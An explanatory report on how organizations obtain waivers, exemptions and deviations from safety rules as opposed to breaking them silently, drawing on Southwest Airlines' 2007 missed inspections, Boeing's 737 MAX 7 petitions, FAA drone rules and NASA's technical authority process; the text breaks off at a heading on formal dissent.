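# Waivers, exemptions and deviations as alternatives to silently breaking safety rules

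## Waivers, exemptions, deviations and breaking a rule silently

Organizations that operate aircraft, spacecraft or warships work under written safety rules, some imposed by regulators and others written by the organizations themselves. Sometimes an organization cannot meet a rule, or judges that it should not. Many rule systems let it ask an authority for permission to depart from the rule, and the authority records its answer. Agencies call this permission a waiver, deviation, exemption, variance or exception, and *relief* is a convenient general word for all of them. Silent noncompliance is a departure that nobody with authority has approved and no record discloses. Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar choice, since several now publish safety frameworks, which are commitments on testing, safeguards and when to hold back a model.

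### Southwest Airlines, March 2007

Southwest Airlines silently broke a safety rule for nine days in March 2007, and a federal inspector knew. The rule was an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues when it finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737–200, –200C, –300, –400, and –500 Series Airplanes* (2004) ordered operators to inspect the fuselage skin of older 737s for fatigue cracks at least every 4,500 flights. An undetected crack could cause sudden fracture and rapid loss of cabin pressure.

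The airline did not know it had missed these inspections until March 14, so the lapse up to then was unintentional. Scovel (2008), the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, told Congress in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* that 46 aircraft were affected. They had made more than 60,000 flights over up to nine months, carrying an estimated six million passengers.

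Southwest was knowingly breaking the rule from March 15, when it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline about the violation. An inspector who learns of such a violation has a duty to make sure the aircraft stay on the ground. He did not ground them, and instead encouraged the airline to use a program that spares carriers the penalty for violations they report themselves. The formal disclosure of March 19 falsely stated that Southwest was back in compliance. The inspector knew this was false, and Southwest officials later said that he had given them verbal permission to keep flying. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights before the airline finished inspecting them on March 23. In *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*, Sabatini (2008), then the FAA's head of safety, said that six had cracks, five of them of the type the directive was meant to catch.

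Southwest Airlines (2008) published interview excerpts in which its chief executive, Gary Kelly, defended the airline. He said it had reported the problem voluntarily and worked out the fix with the FAA, and he cited Boeing's view that the cracks were never unsafe. Boeing may well have been right, but nobody could have known that on March 15, because nobody had yet looked for the cracks.

Southwest had a lawful way to ask for more time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), anyone may ask the FAA to approve a different way of meeting a directive, called an *alternative method of compliance*, or a different deadline, as long as the result is acceptably safe. The operator normally sends the proposal to its principal inspector, who may add comments and forwards it to the manager of the office named in the directive. Only that manager can approve it. Under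 this procedure, the role of the inspector who told Southwest to go ahead was to forward such a request.

If Southwest had asked for approval, it would have had to stop carrying passengers on the 46 aircraft until the manager granted it, because each flight before then is a separate violation. The regulation does allow for flights to a repair facility. The manager might also have refused, since Southwest could say little about the condition of skins it had not inspected. Still, Kelly put the time for the whole re-inspection at ten days, and Scovel found that several of the aircraft had passed repeatedly through airports where mechanics could have done the work. In effect, the airline gave itself a short extension of the deadline without approval, and the procedure exists to consider requests of that kind.

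Two years later the FAA gave the same airline an extension openly. It had found unapproved hinge fittings on some of Southwest's 737s, in an assembly that shields the wing flaps from engine heat. Southwest Airlines (2009) explained that a vendor had subcontracted some machining without the FAA's written approval, and reported that 43 of the 82 affected aircraft had already been fixed. The FAA and the manufacturer both judged that the part would not prevent safe operation. According to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Plan for Southwest Airlines to Replace Unapproved Parts* (2009), the agency let the remaining aircraft fly on condition that the airline inspect each one every seven days, report the results daily and replace every part by December 24. The two cases are not equal, because the airline had no such technical finding in its favor in 2007. But the FAA made the 2009 decision eleven days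 after it discovered the parts, and the conditions were public.

### Four courses

An organization that cannot meet a rule can stop the activity, change the rule, get relief from it, or break it silently. Each option has drawbacks, and those of the three lawful options explain much of the appeal of breaking the rule silently.

Stopping is the default, and it can be very expensive. After the Southwest disclosures, the FAA audited compliance with airworthiness directives across the country and found problems in American Airlines' MD-80 fleet. In April 2008 American grounded more than 350 aircraft and cancelled 3,100 flights, which stranded or inconvenienced more than 250,000 people. Many in the industry thought the FAA had overreacted. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), the report of a panel that the Secretary of Transportation appointed to review the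 FAA's approach to safety, nevertheless opposed requiring inspectors to assess the risk before they act against an aircraft that does not comply with a directive. The panel argued that the criteria for such an assessment could never be unambiguous and that the FAA would lose its ability to act when it had to. On this view, an operator that wants to depart from a directive should have to show in a request for relief that the departure is safe, and an inspector beside a noncompliant aircraft should not have to show that it is unsafe.

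Changing the rule suits an organization that thinks the rule is wrong for everybody, but it is too slow to help an airline with 46 overdue aircraft. The directive on the 737 skins took 15 months, from the FAA's proposal in June 2003 to the final rule in September 2004. During that time, the FAA refused one commenter's request to shrink the area that needed the more sensitive electronic inspection, because it had received new reports of cracking. It accepted another commenter's request to allow additional repair methods.

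A waiver, exemption or deviation keeps the rule in force but lifts it for one party, usually temporarily. It is quicker than making a new rule and cheaper than a long stoppage, but the applicant has to disclose the problem and may be refused. Someone who breaks the rule silently avoids both at first.

### One vocabulary per agency

A regulator grants an exemption to relieve a named party from a regulation. The meanings of *waiver* and *deviation* are less settled. NASA and the US military use them for relief from requirements they impose on their own programs, and which word applies often depends on when the request is made.

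A handbook for software engineers at NASA, in an edition that the agency has since updated, distinguishes deviations from waivers only by timing. A deviation is a documented authorization that releases a project from a requirement before the requirement goes under configuration control, after which nobody may change it without formal approval. A waiver is the same authorization given afterwards. A team that learns during planning that it cannot run a certain test would ask for a deviation, but if it found this out with the software half built, it would ask for a waiver. The label gives a clue to how the need arose but does not indicate how dangerous the departure is.

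NASA has not always followed this usage. NASA's *Waivers Process* (2007), a set of training slides, presented a standard terminology from which managers had dropped *deviation*. A waiver was any written authorization for relief from a requirement. An *exception* was permanent relief from a requirement that did not apply to the project, and according to the slides, "I don't like it" and "I missed it" were not grounds for one. *Variance* was to be used only for the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator of workplace safety. The software handbook, which is later than the slides, uses *deviation* again.

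The Department of Energy ranks the same words by risk. *Requesting a deviation*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations about protecting sensitive information, uses *deviation* as the umbrella term for three grades. A variance is an approved condition that differs from a requirement only technically. A waiver covers a condition that would create a vulnerability if nothing compensated for it. With an exception, the department accepts the risk of a vulnerability. An exception is therefore the most serious of the three at the Energy Department, whereas at NASA in 2007 it only meant that a rule had nothing to do with the project. Counts of "exceptions" or "waivers" at two agencies may well be counts of different things.

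### What a record adds

An aircraft can fly on the same day whether its operator obtains relief from a safety rule or silently breaks it. The two differ in what must happen before the flight and what record remains afterwards.

When a waiver, exemption or deviation is granted, someone has decided before the act, on stated grounds. The Energy Department's rule requires an applicant to identify the specific requirement in writing, explain why it needs the deviation and, where appropriate, describe another way of meeting the requirement. A comparable request from Southwest on March 15 would have had to explain why aircraft with uninspected skins should carry passengers for another week, and how the airline would keep them safe in the meantime. The self-disclosure required no such explanation because it was a way to have a past violation forgiven, on condition that the violation had ended. Sabatini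 told Congress that continued noncompliance after such a report "is not permitted under any circumstances."

Formal relief also records who made the decision. The principal maintenance inspector had no authority to let the flights continue, and his office manager did not grasp how serious the violation was because the disclosure program required no management review. In a later internal inquiry, the inspector admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft and had chosen to avoid a negative effect on the FAA, a reason that would have been hard to defend on an approval form. A signed approval protects the applicant as well. Kelly said that Southwest had understood from the FAA's guidance that it was in compliance, but the airline had only a conversation to cite when the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty. Southwest settled for $7.5 million, which AviationPros reported would double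 if the airline failed to make certain safety improvements.

Approved relief also carries conditions, such as the weekly inspections and the December 2009 deadline, and leaves a record. In 2007 nobody at the FAA could have checked whether Southwest had dealt with every overdue aircraft. The airline first spoke of 100, then formally reported 47, then settled on 46. The FAA did not obtain the tail numbers until November, eight months after the disclosure. In March 2008 the inspector general's staff asked Southwest to validate its figures, and the airline found one more aircraft that had overflown the same directive. NASA's guidance gives another reason to archive approved relief. Projects reuse software, sometimes in a more critical role, and the next team needs to know which requirements the first team did not meet and why.

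However, a record does little if nobody acts on it. Between December 2006 and March 2008, Southwest made eight disclosures of violations of four directives, and the FAA accepted five of them into its program. For the missed skin inspections, the FAA accepted a remedy of counseling the staff responsible and adding one employee. The violations kept recurring while all of this was on file.

### Normalization of deviance

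The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual process by which people come to accept as normal what their own standards first marked as a sign of danger. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003. In *System Effects*, she compares the two accidents. Before each, a known flaw recurred flight after flight, and engineers assessed it and judged it safe to fly. Some missions showed less damage than the one before, which suggested that the engineers had solved the problem. Other incidents were so odd that nobody expected them to happen again. Eventually the flaw appeared so regularly that it seemed to confirm that the shuttle was working as predicted.

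Vaughan's engineers were not breaking rules in secret, although the word *deviance* can suggest that they were. She writes that everyone at the agency knew about both problems, and the staff were convinced that by following all the rules they had done everything possible to make the missions safe. Before every launch, a four-tiered formal review, adversarial by design and open to all, examined the risk assessments and ratified the decisions to fly.

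This complicates the lesson from Southwest, where a decision bypassed proper procedure and a written request to the right manager would clearly have been an improvement. NASA had plenty of procedure. A formal system of waivers and exemptions may therefore either prevent normalization of deviance or only document it. Much seems to depend on what the approving authority can find out for itself. The senior reviewers Vaughan studied relied on the project groups for their engineering information, and each finding that a flaw was acceptable went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment. A manager who rules on a request for relief knowing only what the applicant wrote is in much the same position.

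## Asking the FAA for an exemption or for a new rule

The FAA normally publishes a summary of each exemption request and accepts comments from anyone before it decides. These comments can give the official deciding the request information that the applicant left out. The procedure is in Part 11 of Title 14 (aviation and space flight) of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 11 also covers petitions for rulemaking, in which anyone may ask the agency to write, amend or repeal a rule for everybody.

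An exemption can cover more rules than the alternative method of compliance that Southwest could have requested in 2007, which applies only to airworthiness directives. A petition for exemption can concern almost any regulation in Title 14, from pilot licensing to wing strength, although a separate part covers requests for relief from the rules on commercial space launches.

### What a petition must contain

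The FAA's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (Part 11) lists what a petition for exemption must contain. The petitioner must cite the specific sections it wants relief from, state how much relief it wants, and explain why. It must also make arguments about the public interest and safety.

To show that an exemption is in the public interest, the applicant has to explain how it would benefit the public as a whole. Savings for the applicant are therefore a weak argument unless passengers or other people share in them. The applicant also has to show either that the exemption would not adversely affect safety, or that it would provide a level of safety at least equal to that provided by the rule, which is called an *equivalent level of safety*. On its page for applicants, *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking*, the FAA puts the standard more simply, saying that it may grant an exemption that is in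 the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety.

Under this test, the FAA compares the applicant with one who obeys the rule. Suppose an operator cannot fit a required instrument and offers to fly only in daylight. Its daylight flights without the instrument have to be as safe as flights with it. Showing that other aircraft already fly without the instrument would not help, because those aircraft do not provide the level of safety that the rule does. Boeing's petition, discussed below, ran into this difficulty.

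The petitioner also supplies a short summary for publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. A petitioner that wants to use the exemption abroad must say why. The FAA then checks the exemption against international standards. If the exemption doesn't meet them, the FAA can still allow it and notify the International Civil Aviation Organization of the difference, but another country may refuse to let the aircraft operate there.

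Applicants must file 120 days before they need the exemption to take effect. As of August 2026, this requirement was still in *How and to whom do I submit my petition for rulemaking* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulations. According to the FAA's page for applicants, the same lead time applies to extensions of an existing exemption, and the agency may close an incomplete petition without acting on it. Part 11 sets no deadline for the FAA's decision, so an applicant who files on time may still have no answer when it needs one.

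The four-month lead time makes the procedure useless to an airline that has just discovered 46 aircraft overdue for inspection. The procedure suits problems that an organization can foresee, such as a new design that will not meet a standard. For emergencies, aviation rules contain exceptions that a pilot can use without a petition.

### Comment, decision and reconsideration

The published notice gives the petitioner's name, the rules concerned and the petition's summary, and asks for comments, usually within 20 days. That is a short time for an outsider to find the notice, read a technical petition and write a reply, but the comment period lets people with no stake in the applicant's success give the agency facts.

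The FAA may skip publication and comment on a petition if there is good cause not to delay. It considers whether a grant would set a precedent, whether the relief is identical to exemptions it has granted before, whether delay would harm the petitioner, and whether the petitioner filed on time. These factors are sensible for any single request, since comments on a petition identical to dozens of earlier ones would add little. But they also mean that the most common exemptions receive the least outside scrutiny, so a weakness in the original reasoning could persist through many repeats.

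The FAA gives its decision in writing and puts a copy in the public docket, the online file for the case. Part 11 has no general list of conditions for a grant and no maximum duration, so both depend on the individual decision.

An exemption granted to Boeing in September 2023 illustrates the kind of terms the FAA sets. While seeking certification of the 737 MAX 7, Boeing had discovered that the stall management yaw damper, which supplies data to the stall warning system, did not meet rules on withstanding lightning and radiation. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that the unit's failure could make the rudder oscillate, which the FAA classed as a catastrophic failure. The agency nevertheless agreed with Boeing that the scenario was "not a practical possibility" and granted the exemption 82 days after Boeing's letter of June 29. Boeing had to submit instructions for retrofitting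 the software by August 1, 2025, and no MAX 7 could fly after March 1, 2027 without the corrected version.

The written terms proved useful almost immediately. FAA staff told FlightGlobal that the MAX 8 and MAX 9 would also need the update, then retracted this and pointed to the text of the approval.

If the FAA denies a petition, the petitioner has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. The petitioner must present a significant new fact and explain why the original petition left it out, or show that the FAA made an important factual error or misread a law, regulation or precedent. Disagreeing with how the agency weighed the evidence is not one of the listed grounds. Part 11 has no equivalent procedure for people who commented against a petition that the FAA then granted.

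### Boeing's petition for the 737 MAX 7

Boeing filed another petition for the MAX 7 in late 2023, over a defect that affects every version of the MAX. A system heats the inlet, the front of each engine's casing, to keep ice from forming. Leaving the heat on wastes energy but does no damage on older 737s, which have metal inlets, whereas the inner wall of the MAX's inlet is a carbon composite. Flight tests and analysis showed that using the system in dry air for more than five minutes could overheat the composite until it failed, at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine speed.

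In its July order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), the FAA warned that the inlet could break away. Debris might then damage the fuselage or a window, endangering passengers seated behind the wing, or strike the wing or tail and cause loss of control. Losing the inlet would also add so much drag that an aircraft on some routes could run out of fuel. Nobody had reported such a failure in service.

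The FAA ordered a change to the flight manual for the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already carrying passengers. The change prohibited pilots from using the system in flight except in actual or anticipated icing conditions. The agency also barred airlines from dispatching an aircraft with an anti-ice valve locked open. It issued the order without prior public comment because of the danger, and estimated the cost at one hour's labor, or $85, for each of 402 aircraft on the US register. It called the order an interim action while Boeing developed a modification.

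The MAX 7 was in a different position because the FAA had not yet certified it, and an aircraft with a known noncompliance cannot get a certificate without an exemption. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023), Boeing asked for relief through May 31, 2026 from parts of five sections of the airworthiness standards and of an appendix, including rules on materials, the protection of structure and the analysis of system failures. Boeing would develop and certify a permanent fix in that time.

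Boeing's compensating measure was the limitation that already applied to the other models: pilots would have to turn the system off after leaving icing conditions. Gates (2024) reported in the Seattle Times article *Boeing wants FAA to exempt MAX 7 from safety rules* that no cockpit alert would remind them.

Boeing argued that a breakup was "extremely improbable" because it would take multiple independent system failures under specific conditions. It also pointed to 6.5 million flight hours since 2017 without a reported case of parts coming off because of overheating, and argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9 already in service.

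The flight record could not establish Boeing's claim by itself. Zero events in 6.5 million hours is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one per 2.2 million hours. FAA guidance associates "extremely improbable" with a rate of around one per billion hours. The case therefore rested on the company's risk analysis.

Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, two retired FAA safety engineers, disputed that analysis. They were advising the Foundation for Aviation Safety, which a former Boeing manager had set up after the two fatal MAX crashes. They could not find the multiple failures Boeing described, and thought a pilot forgetting to flip a switch was enough to cause the damage. Dostert added that the same lapse could damage both engines at once. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, told Gates that it was "not uncommon" for crews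 on other aircraft to leave the system on by mistake.

The main dispute was whether to count a pilot's forgetting as one of the failures. If pilots almost always follow the manual, the damage requires an unusual combination of events. If they forget to turn the system off once every few thousand flights, the probability of damage depends on how often that lapse coincides with the dangerous atmospheric conditions, and "extremely improbable" becomes much harder to defend. Boeing's critics won this argument, at least in public, because people are known to forget.

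Matching the MAX 8 and MAX 9 also does not show that the MAX 7 would be as safe as an aircraft that met the rule, because those aircraft had the same defect. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, told Gates that the only alternative to the manual change for the older models was to ground the fleet, which he did not think the risk justified. He said the FAA could wait for the fix on an aircraft that had yet to enter service. Cox also doubted that the procedure was practical, because a crew flying in and out of cloud tops would have to keep switching the system on and off. They might leave it off when they re-entered cloud, then send accumulated ice into the engine when they turned it back on.

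The comment period ran from December 4 to December 24, the day the foundation filed its objection. Gates's article appeared on January 5, 2024. That evening a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the petition became much harder to defend politically. On January 24, Senator Tammy Duckworth, chair of the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, urged the FAA to deny the petition. Duckworth (2024) called the arrangement a single point of failure subject to human error and argued that an exemption would weaken Boeing's incentive to fix the defect on any of its aircraft.

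Boeing withdrew the request on January 29, before the FAA had ruled. FlightGlobal quoted the company as saying it was confident that its proposal followed established processes to ensure safety, but that it would "instead incorporate an engineering solution" during certification. It is hard to know how much the technical objections contributed to the withdrawal and how much the panel did. Publishing the petition mattered either way, because the engineers, the union and the senator would otherwise have had nothing to object to.

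On August 3, 2026, nine weeks after the exemption would have expired, the FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned anti-ice system that prevents the inlet from overheating. Boeing thus lost up to two and a half years of MAX 7 flights, but the anti-ice system cannot account for all of the delay because the FAA also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts.

The withdrawal did not make aircraft already in service any safer. In The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*, Tajer welcomed the news but noted that hundreds of MAX jets were still flying with the same risk and still depended on pilots' memory. Refusing an exemption prevents the additional risk that the applicant wanted to create, but it does not remove the risk that the regulator has already accepted elsewhere.

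### When to ask for a new rule

A petition for an exemption makes sense when the difficulty is particular to the applicant and temporary. Boeing's anti-ice petition was at least the right type of request, because the defect was in its own design, most other manufacturers had no use for the relief, and the company expected to have a fix by 2026. A petition for rulemaking is better when the difficulty is general and lasting, because repeated exemptions will not resolve it.

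In a petition for rulemaking, the petitioner proposes the language of the new or amended rule, or identifies the language it wants removed. It explains why the change would be in the public interest and provides whatever data it has. The FAA may also ask about the costs and benefits to society and the burden on small businesses. The petitioner does not have to show an equivalent level of safety, because it is disputing the level that the rule sets or the means by which the rule achieves it.

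The FAA generally does not invite comment on a petition for rulemaking. If it agrees with the petitioner, it publishes a proposal for public comment within six months of receiving the petition. It may also add the petition to a project already under way or send the subject to an advisory committee. If the idea may have merit but does not address an immediate safety concern, or if other work has priority, the agency may dismiss the petition and keep the arguments in a database for future reference. A petitioner with a good case can therefore wait indefinitely, which is a strong reason to ask for an exemption even when the rule itself is the problem.

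Some problems are permanent but affect only one design. When an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing standards do not adequately cover, the FAA can issue a *special condition*, a regulation that applies only to that design. It adds a missing safety standard, whereas an exemption excuses its holder from an existing one.

### Drones, from exemptions to a general rule

Drones are the clearest recent case of a problem with the rules that was general and lasting from the start. Aviation rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board. A camera drone has no cockpit in which to carry a flight manual, and maintaining one like an airliner made little sense. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace, and Section 333 of the same law let the government clear some of them to fly before general rules existed.

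Commercial drone operators still needed exemptions from the rules written for crewed aircraft. In September 2014 the FAA granted the first ones under this arrangement to six film and television companies. In place of the rules the companies could not meet, the FAA required operators to hold a private pilot certificate, keep the drone in sight, fly only within a controlled area on the set, inspect the aircraft before each flight and not fly at night.

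Two years later the agency had granted more than 5,000 exemptions. Real estate photographers, farmers and bridge inspectors were asking for much the same relief on much the same grounds, so the FAA was in effect applying a general rule for small drones one case at a time. It made the rule official with Part 107, which took effect in August 2016. A person who passes a knowledge test may fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business, normally no higher than 400 feet and within sight. The exemptions had given the agency practical experience with such flights before it wrote the rule, but applicants had spent time and money on legal fees to get them.

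The FAA can waive certain Part 107 limits for an operator that shows it can conduct the flight safely under the terms of the waiver. This procedure is simpler than Part 11's because it has no published petition and no separate public-interest test. In the early years, most waivers were for flying at night. In 2021, as in 2016, the FAA wrote a commonly granted exception into the rules, this time allowing operators with suitable lights and updated training to fly at night without a waiver.

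Flights beyond the pilot's sight have been slower to follow that course. They make drones useful for inspecting long pipelines or delivering parcels, but a pilot who cannot see the drone also cannot see a helicopter coming toward it. Part 107 allows waivers of the requirement to keep the drone in sight, except for carrying other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies have had to become certificated air carriers and obtain exemptions as well. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a pilot program that the agency ran between 2017 and 2020 to test the integration of drone operations.

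In 2024 Congress set deadlines for a general rule, and Ryan (2026) gives the timetable in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had four months to publish a proposal but missed the September 2024 deadline by nearly 11 months, publishing the proposed rule, Part 108, on August 7, 2025. The rule would let operators fly aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds beyond the pilot's sight under standing permits or certificates, which would replace most individual approvals. A final rule was due 16 months after the proposal, on December 7, 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had had the draft since July 10 and was still reviewing it on December 3.

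The FAA has continued to grant individual approvals in the meantime. In November 2026, it authorized the drone maker Skyways to fly beyond the pilot's sight from a Shell facility in Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*).

Besides bureaucracy, the delay has to do with who bears the burden of safety. An applicant for an exemption must make the unusual flight safe, but a general rule can shift some of that burden to other people, as Part 108 would. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and those flying over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the comment period on these provisions in January 2026, and a later report by Congress's audit office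 found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) set the promise of the rule against these safety fears. The 5,000 exemptions for camera drones kept low and in sight gave the pilot of an old aircraft without a transmitter little reason for concern, but a change in who must yield would affect that pilot directly.

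The drone cases suggest that a regulator should consider a new rule after a run of similar exemptions, such as those for film sets in 2014. They also suggest that it can be right to keep deciding individually for a while, when the cases are still few or differ in ways the regulator does not yet understand. A route over open water to a platform, for example, differs from a delivery round above a suburb.

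### Do exceptions make rules fairer or weaker?

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, addressed these questions in its nonbinding Recommendation 2017-7, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (December 2017). The Conference suggests that agencies consider letting people apply for relief by showing that they will achieve a rule's purpose in another way, and that agencies draft rules so that nobody needs relief routinely. It also suggests that an agency consider revising a rule after approving many similar requests.

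The conference also recommends that agencies treat similar applicants alike, announce how long each waiver or exemption lasts, and publish their standards and, where practicable, written reasons for each decision. They should consider seeking public comment before they approve a request. Part 11 already provides for comment and for decisions in a public docket. It does not require the FAA to set or announce an end date, though the FAA's grant for the yaw damper had one.

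Courts have long accepted general rules partly because relief from them is possible. The leading American case is *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969). A Chicago radio station wanted to broadcast at night despite rules that reserved its frequency for distant stations, and the Federal Communications Commission refused with little explanation. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back. It reasoned that an agency may govern by general rules partly because it has a "safety valve" for special circumstances, and that a rule is more likely to be undercut if it takes no account of hardship. It added that an agency need not let waivers undermine its rules. The commission refused the station again, with better reasons, and the court upheld the refusal in 1972.

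The same court struck down a waiver in *Northeast Cellular v. FCC* (1990). The commission had excused an applicant for a cellular license from a financing requirement without stating a clear standard. The judges held that an agency must explain why special circumstances justify a waiver and why the waiver serves the public interest. This requirement is meant to keep the agency from favoring one party and to let others know when they could expect the same treatment. These cases support exceptions only when the agency gives reasons it would be willing to apply to the next applicant.

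The legal scholar Richard Epstein is much more suspicious of waivers. In his essay *Government by Waiver* (2011), he argued that the power to excuse some firms from burdensome rules lets officials reward friends and punish critics. A company that expects to need a waiver therefore has reason to keep quiet. Large firms also have lawyers to request waivers, while their smaller competitors may bear the cost of the rule. On this view, a rule that requires many waivers is a bad rule, and the waivers help it survive by silencing the people most able to complain about it.

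Epstein's objection is strongest where agencies decide privately under a vague standard. It applies less well to a petition that the FAA publishes with the applicant's name on it. Even when petitions are published, though, each exception can become an argument for the next. When Boeing asked for the MAX 7 to fly on the same terms as the MAX 8 and MAX 9, it was appealing to equal treatment, the principle that is supposed to keep exceptions fair. But the FAA had accepted those terms for the older models because the alternative was grounding them. To treat applicants equally, a regulator that forgets why it made an allowance will extend it to others who do not share the reason for it.

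The same aircraft also needed relief repeatedly. In 2022, after Boeing's chief executive threatened to cancel the MAX 10, Congress amended a law so that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 could be certified without meeting a new standard for crew alerts. The yaw damper exemption and the anti-ice petition followed in 2023. In January 2025, according to FlightGlobal, Boeing asked for relief through October 2028 from stricter reliability requirements for yaw damper software on the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

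In its 2025 request, Boeing wrote that the yaw damper had logged more than 270 million flight hours on the MAX and the previous generation of 737s. It also argued that a refusal would delay an improvement to the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings from such sensors had contributed to both MAX crashes. The Air Line Pilots Association replied that Boeing should finish certifying the system before the aircraft entered service, and that three and a half years was too long. Either side might have been right about the yaw damper. Part 11 has the FAA judge each petition on its own merits and does not require anyone to consider how many other exceptions the same aircraft already has.

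## Who may approve a departure at NASA and in the US military

NASA and the US military write most of their own safety rules and also grant relief from them, whereas Boeing and Southwest needed relief from an outside regulator. The applicant and the approving authority therefore usually belong to the same organization and may want the same launch, so it matters who inside the organization can approve a departure.

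A program manager may learn two weeks before a launch that a valve does not meet a standard. She knows the hardware well, which is a good reason to consult her. But she will certainly miss the launch date if she refuses to approve the departure, and very likely nothing will go wrong if she approves it. She could approve too many requests for years without being reckless or having an accident. Before the loss of Challenger, the manager of the shuttle's booster project waived his own launch constraint for one flight after another.

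### NASA's technical authorities

At NASA, officials whom the program does not pay decide whether to approve a departure. NASA calls both this arrangement and the officials in it *technical authority*. The engineering authority covers design and engineering standards, the safety and mission assurance authority covers safety, reliability and quality, and the health and medical authority covers medical standards. The rules are in the agency's requirements for managing space flight programs, which NASA (2024) reissued as an interim directive with a one-year term. Authority over engineering and safety passes from the administrator to the associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant, and then to the chief engineer and the chief of safety and mission assurance. It then passes to the directors of NASA's field centers, and from them to individual engineers and safety officers.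 Each delegation must be formal and traceable to the administrator.

NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides for managers, says that engineers funded by a program cannot hold technical authority, however expert they are, because "an individual cannot grade his or her own work." On some programs, the chief engineer also ran the program's systems engineering. That person could not decide alone whether to grant relief from program-level requirements, and could not hold any power to waive center or agency requirements.

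The organization that established a requirement decides requests for relief from it, unless it has formally delegated that power. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains that this organization knows best why the requirement exists and can learn from the requests where it may need review. The applicant also has to inform the next level of management, because someone there may have relied on the requirement in a risk analysis without the applicant's knowledge.

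The 2007 slides illustrate this with a pressure vessel. NASA sets a minimum safety factor, which is the ratio of the load that would break the vessel to the highest load expected in use. Suppose the minimum is 1.5 and a project chooses 1.75 because it distrusts a new material. If the extra margin later makes the vessel too heavy, the project can return to 1.5 on its own authority, because it imposed the additional 0.25 itself. To go below the minimum, to 1.4, it needs a technical authority's approval.

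### From request to decision

NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010, last amended in 2021) sets out the procedure for safety requirements. A request starts when a worker finds that a job cannot meet a requirement. The worker and the supervisor check whether that requirement derives from a higher one, because relief from a project's rule is useless if the agency's rule behind it still applies. The manager responsible for the work signs the request, and a coordinator in the center's safety office helps complete the form.

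Each request covers only one document. The applicant copies the exact text of the requirement and writes a proposed replacement, which becomes binding if NASA approves it. Unless the requirement does not apply, an applicant who wants to skip a test must therefore propose an enforceable alternative.

The applicant also states how long it needs the relief, whether the relief covers a single item or a fleet, and whether the relief could endanger the public, NASA staff or contractors. The applicant must quantify the change in risk, describe measures that would reduce the risk, and state the net change with those measures in place. An applicant who believes the risk stays the same must explain why.

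The safety office then recruits reviewers. A specialist examines the risk estimate and the replacement text, and staff from other fields, such as law or medicine, may also review the request. Every reviewer writes an evaluation and circles "Concur" or "Reject." Each technical authority involved supplies at least two signatures, one for the risk and one for policy. The file must include every concern raised, and the office must notify any contractors the relief would affect.

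The director or head of safety at a NASA center decides most requests. The chief of safety and mission assurance in Washington decides those involving requirements for human-rated spacecraft, orbital debris, mishap reporting and launches of radioactive material. The chief also decides when the relief is for a center director personally, or when an applicant appeals against a refusal. If someone files a formal dissent against a center's decision, authority over that request passes to the chief. NASA cannot waive federal or state regulations unless the body that issued them allows it, and negotiations over requirements from outside the agency can take several months.

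The standard's drafters wrote that they had to weigh thorough control of safety requirements against burdening local managers with "excessive bureaucracy." Requiring this many signatures gives a busy team a reason not to start the form, and reviewers can only examine departures that somebody reports.

### Who accepts the risk

At NASA, a departure can proceed only after a technical authority approves it and a manager on the program's side then accepts the risk in writing. The technical authority's approval means that the request fits NASA policy, that the applicant has quantified the risk, and that the right people have reviewed it. The manager must be senior to the person who made the request and at least equal in rank to the technical authority. If the safety chief in Washington grants the relief, the head of a mission directorate, one of the divisions that run NASA's programs, must accept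 the risk.

Under this division, the technical authority decides whether the program may depart from the requirement, and the manager decides whether the mission justifies the added risk. Neither can make the other's decision. The weakness is that an engineer may approve a departure assuming that someone senior will weigh the risk, while the manager may assume that the experts have already cleared it.

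When the risk is to human safety, NASA also requires formal consent from the people who will take it, or from their official spokesperson and supervisors. An astronaut can therefore refuse in principle, but may find it hard to object while hoping for a seat on a later flight. How meaningful the consent is also depends on what the crew knows about the hazard. NASA does not require consent from members of the public near a launch site, and the manager accepts the risk for them on behalf of the US government.

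### Formal dissent

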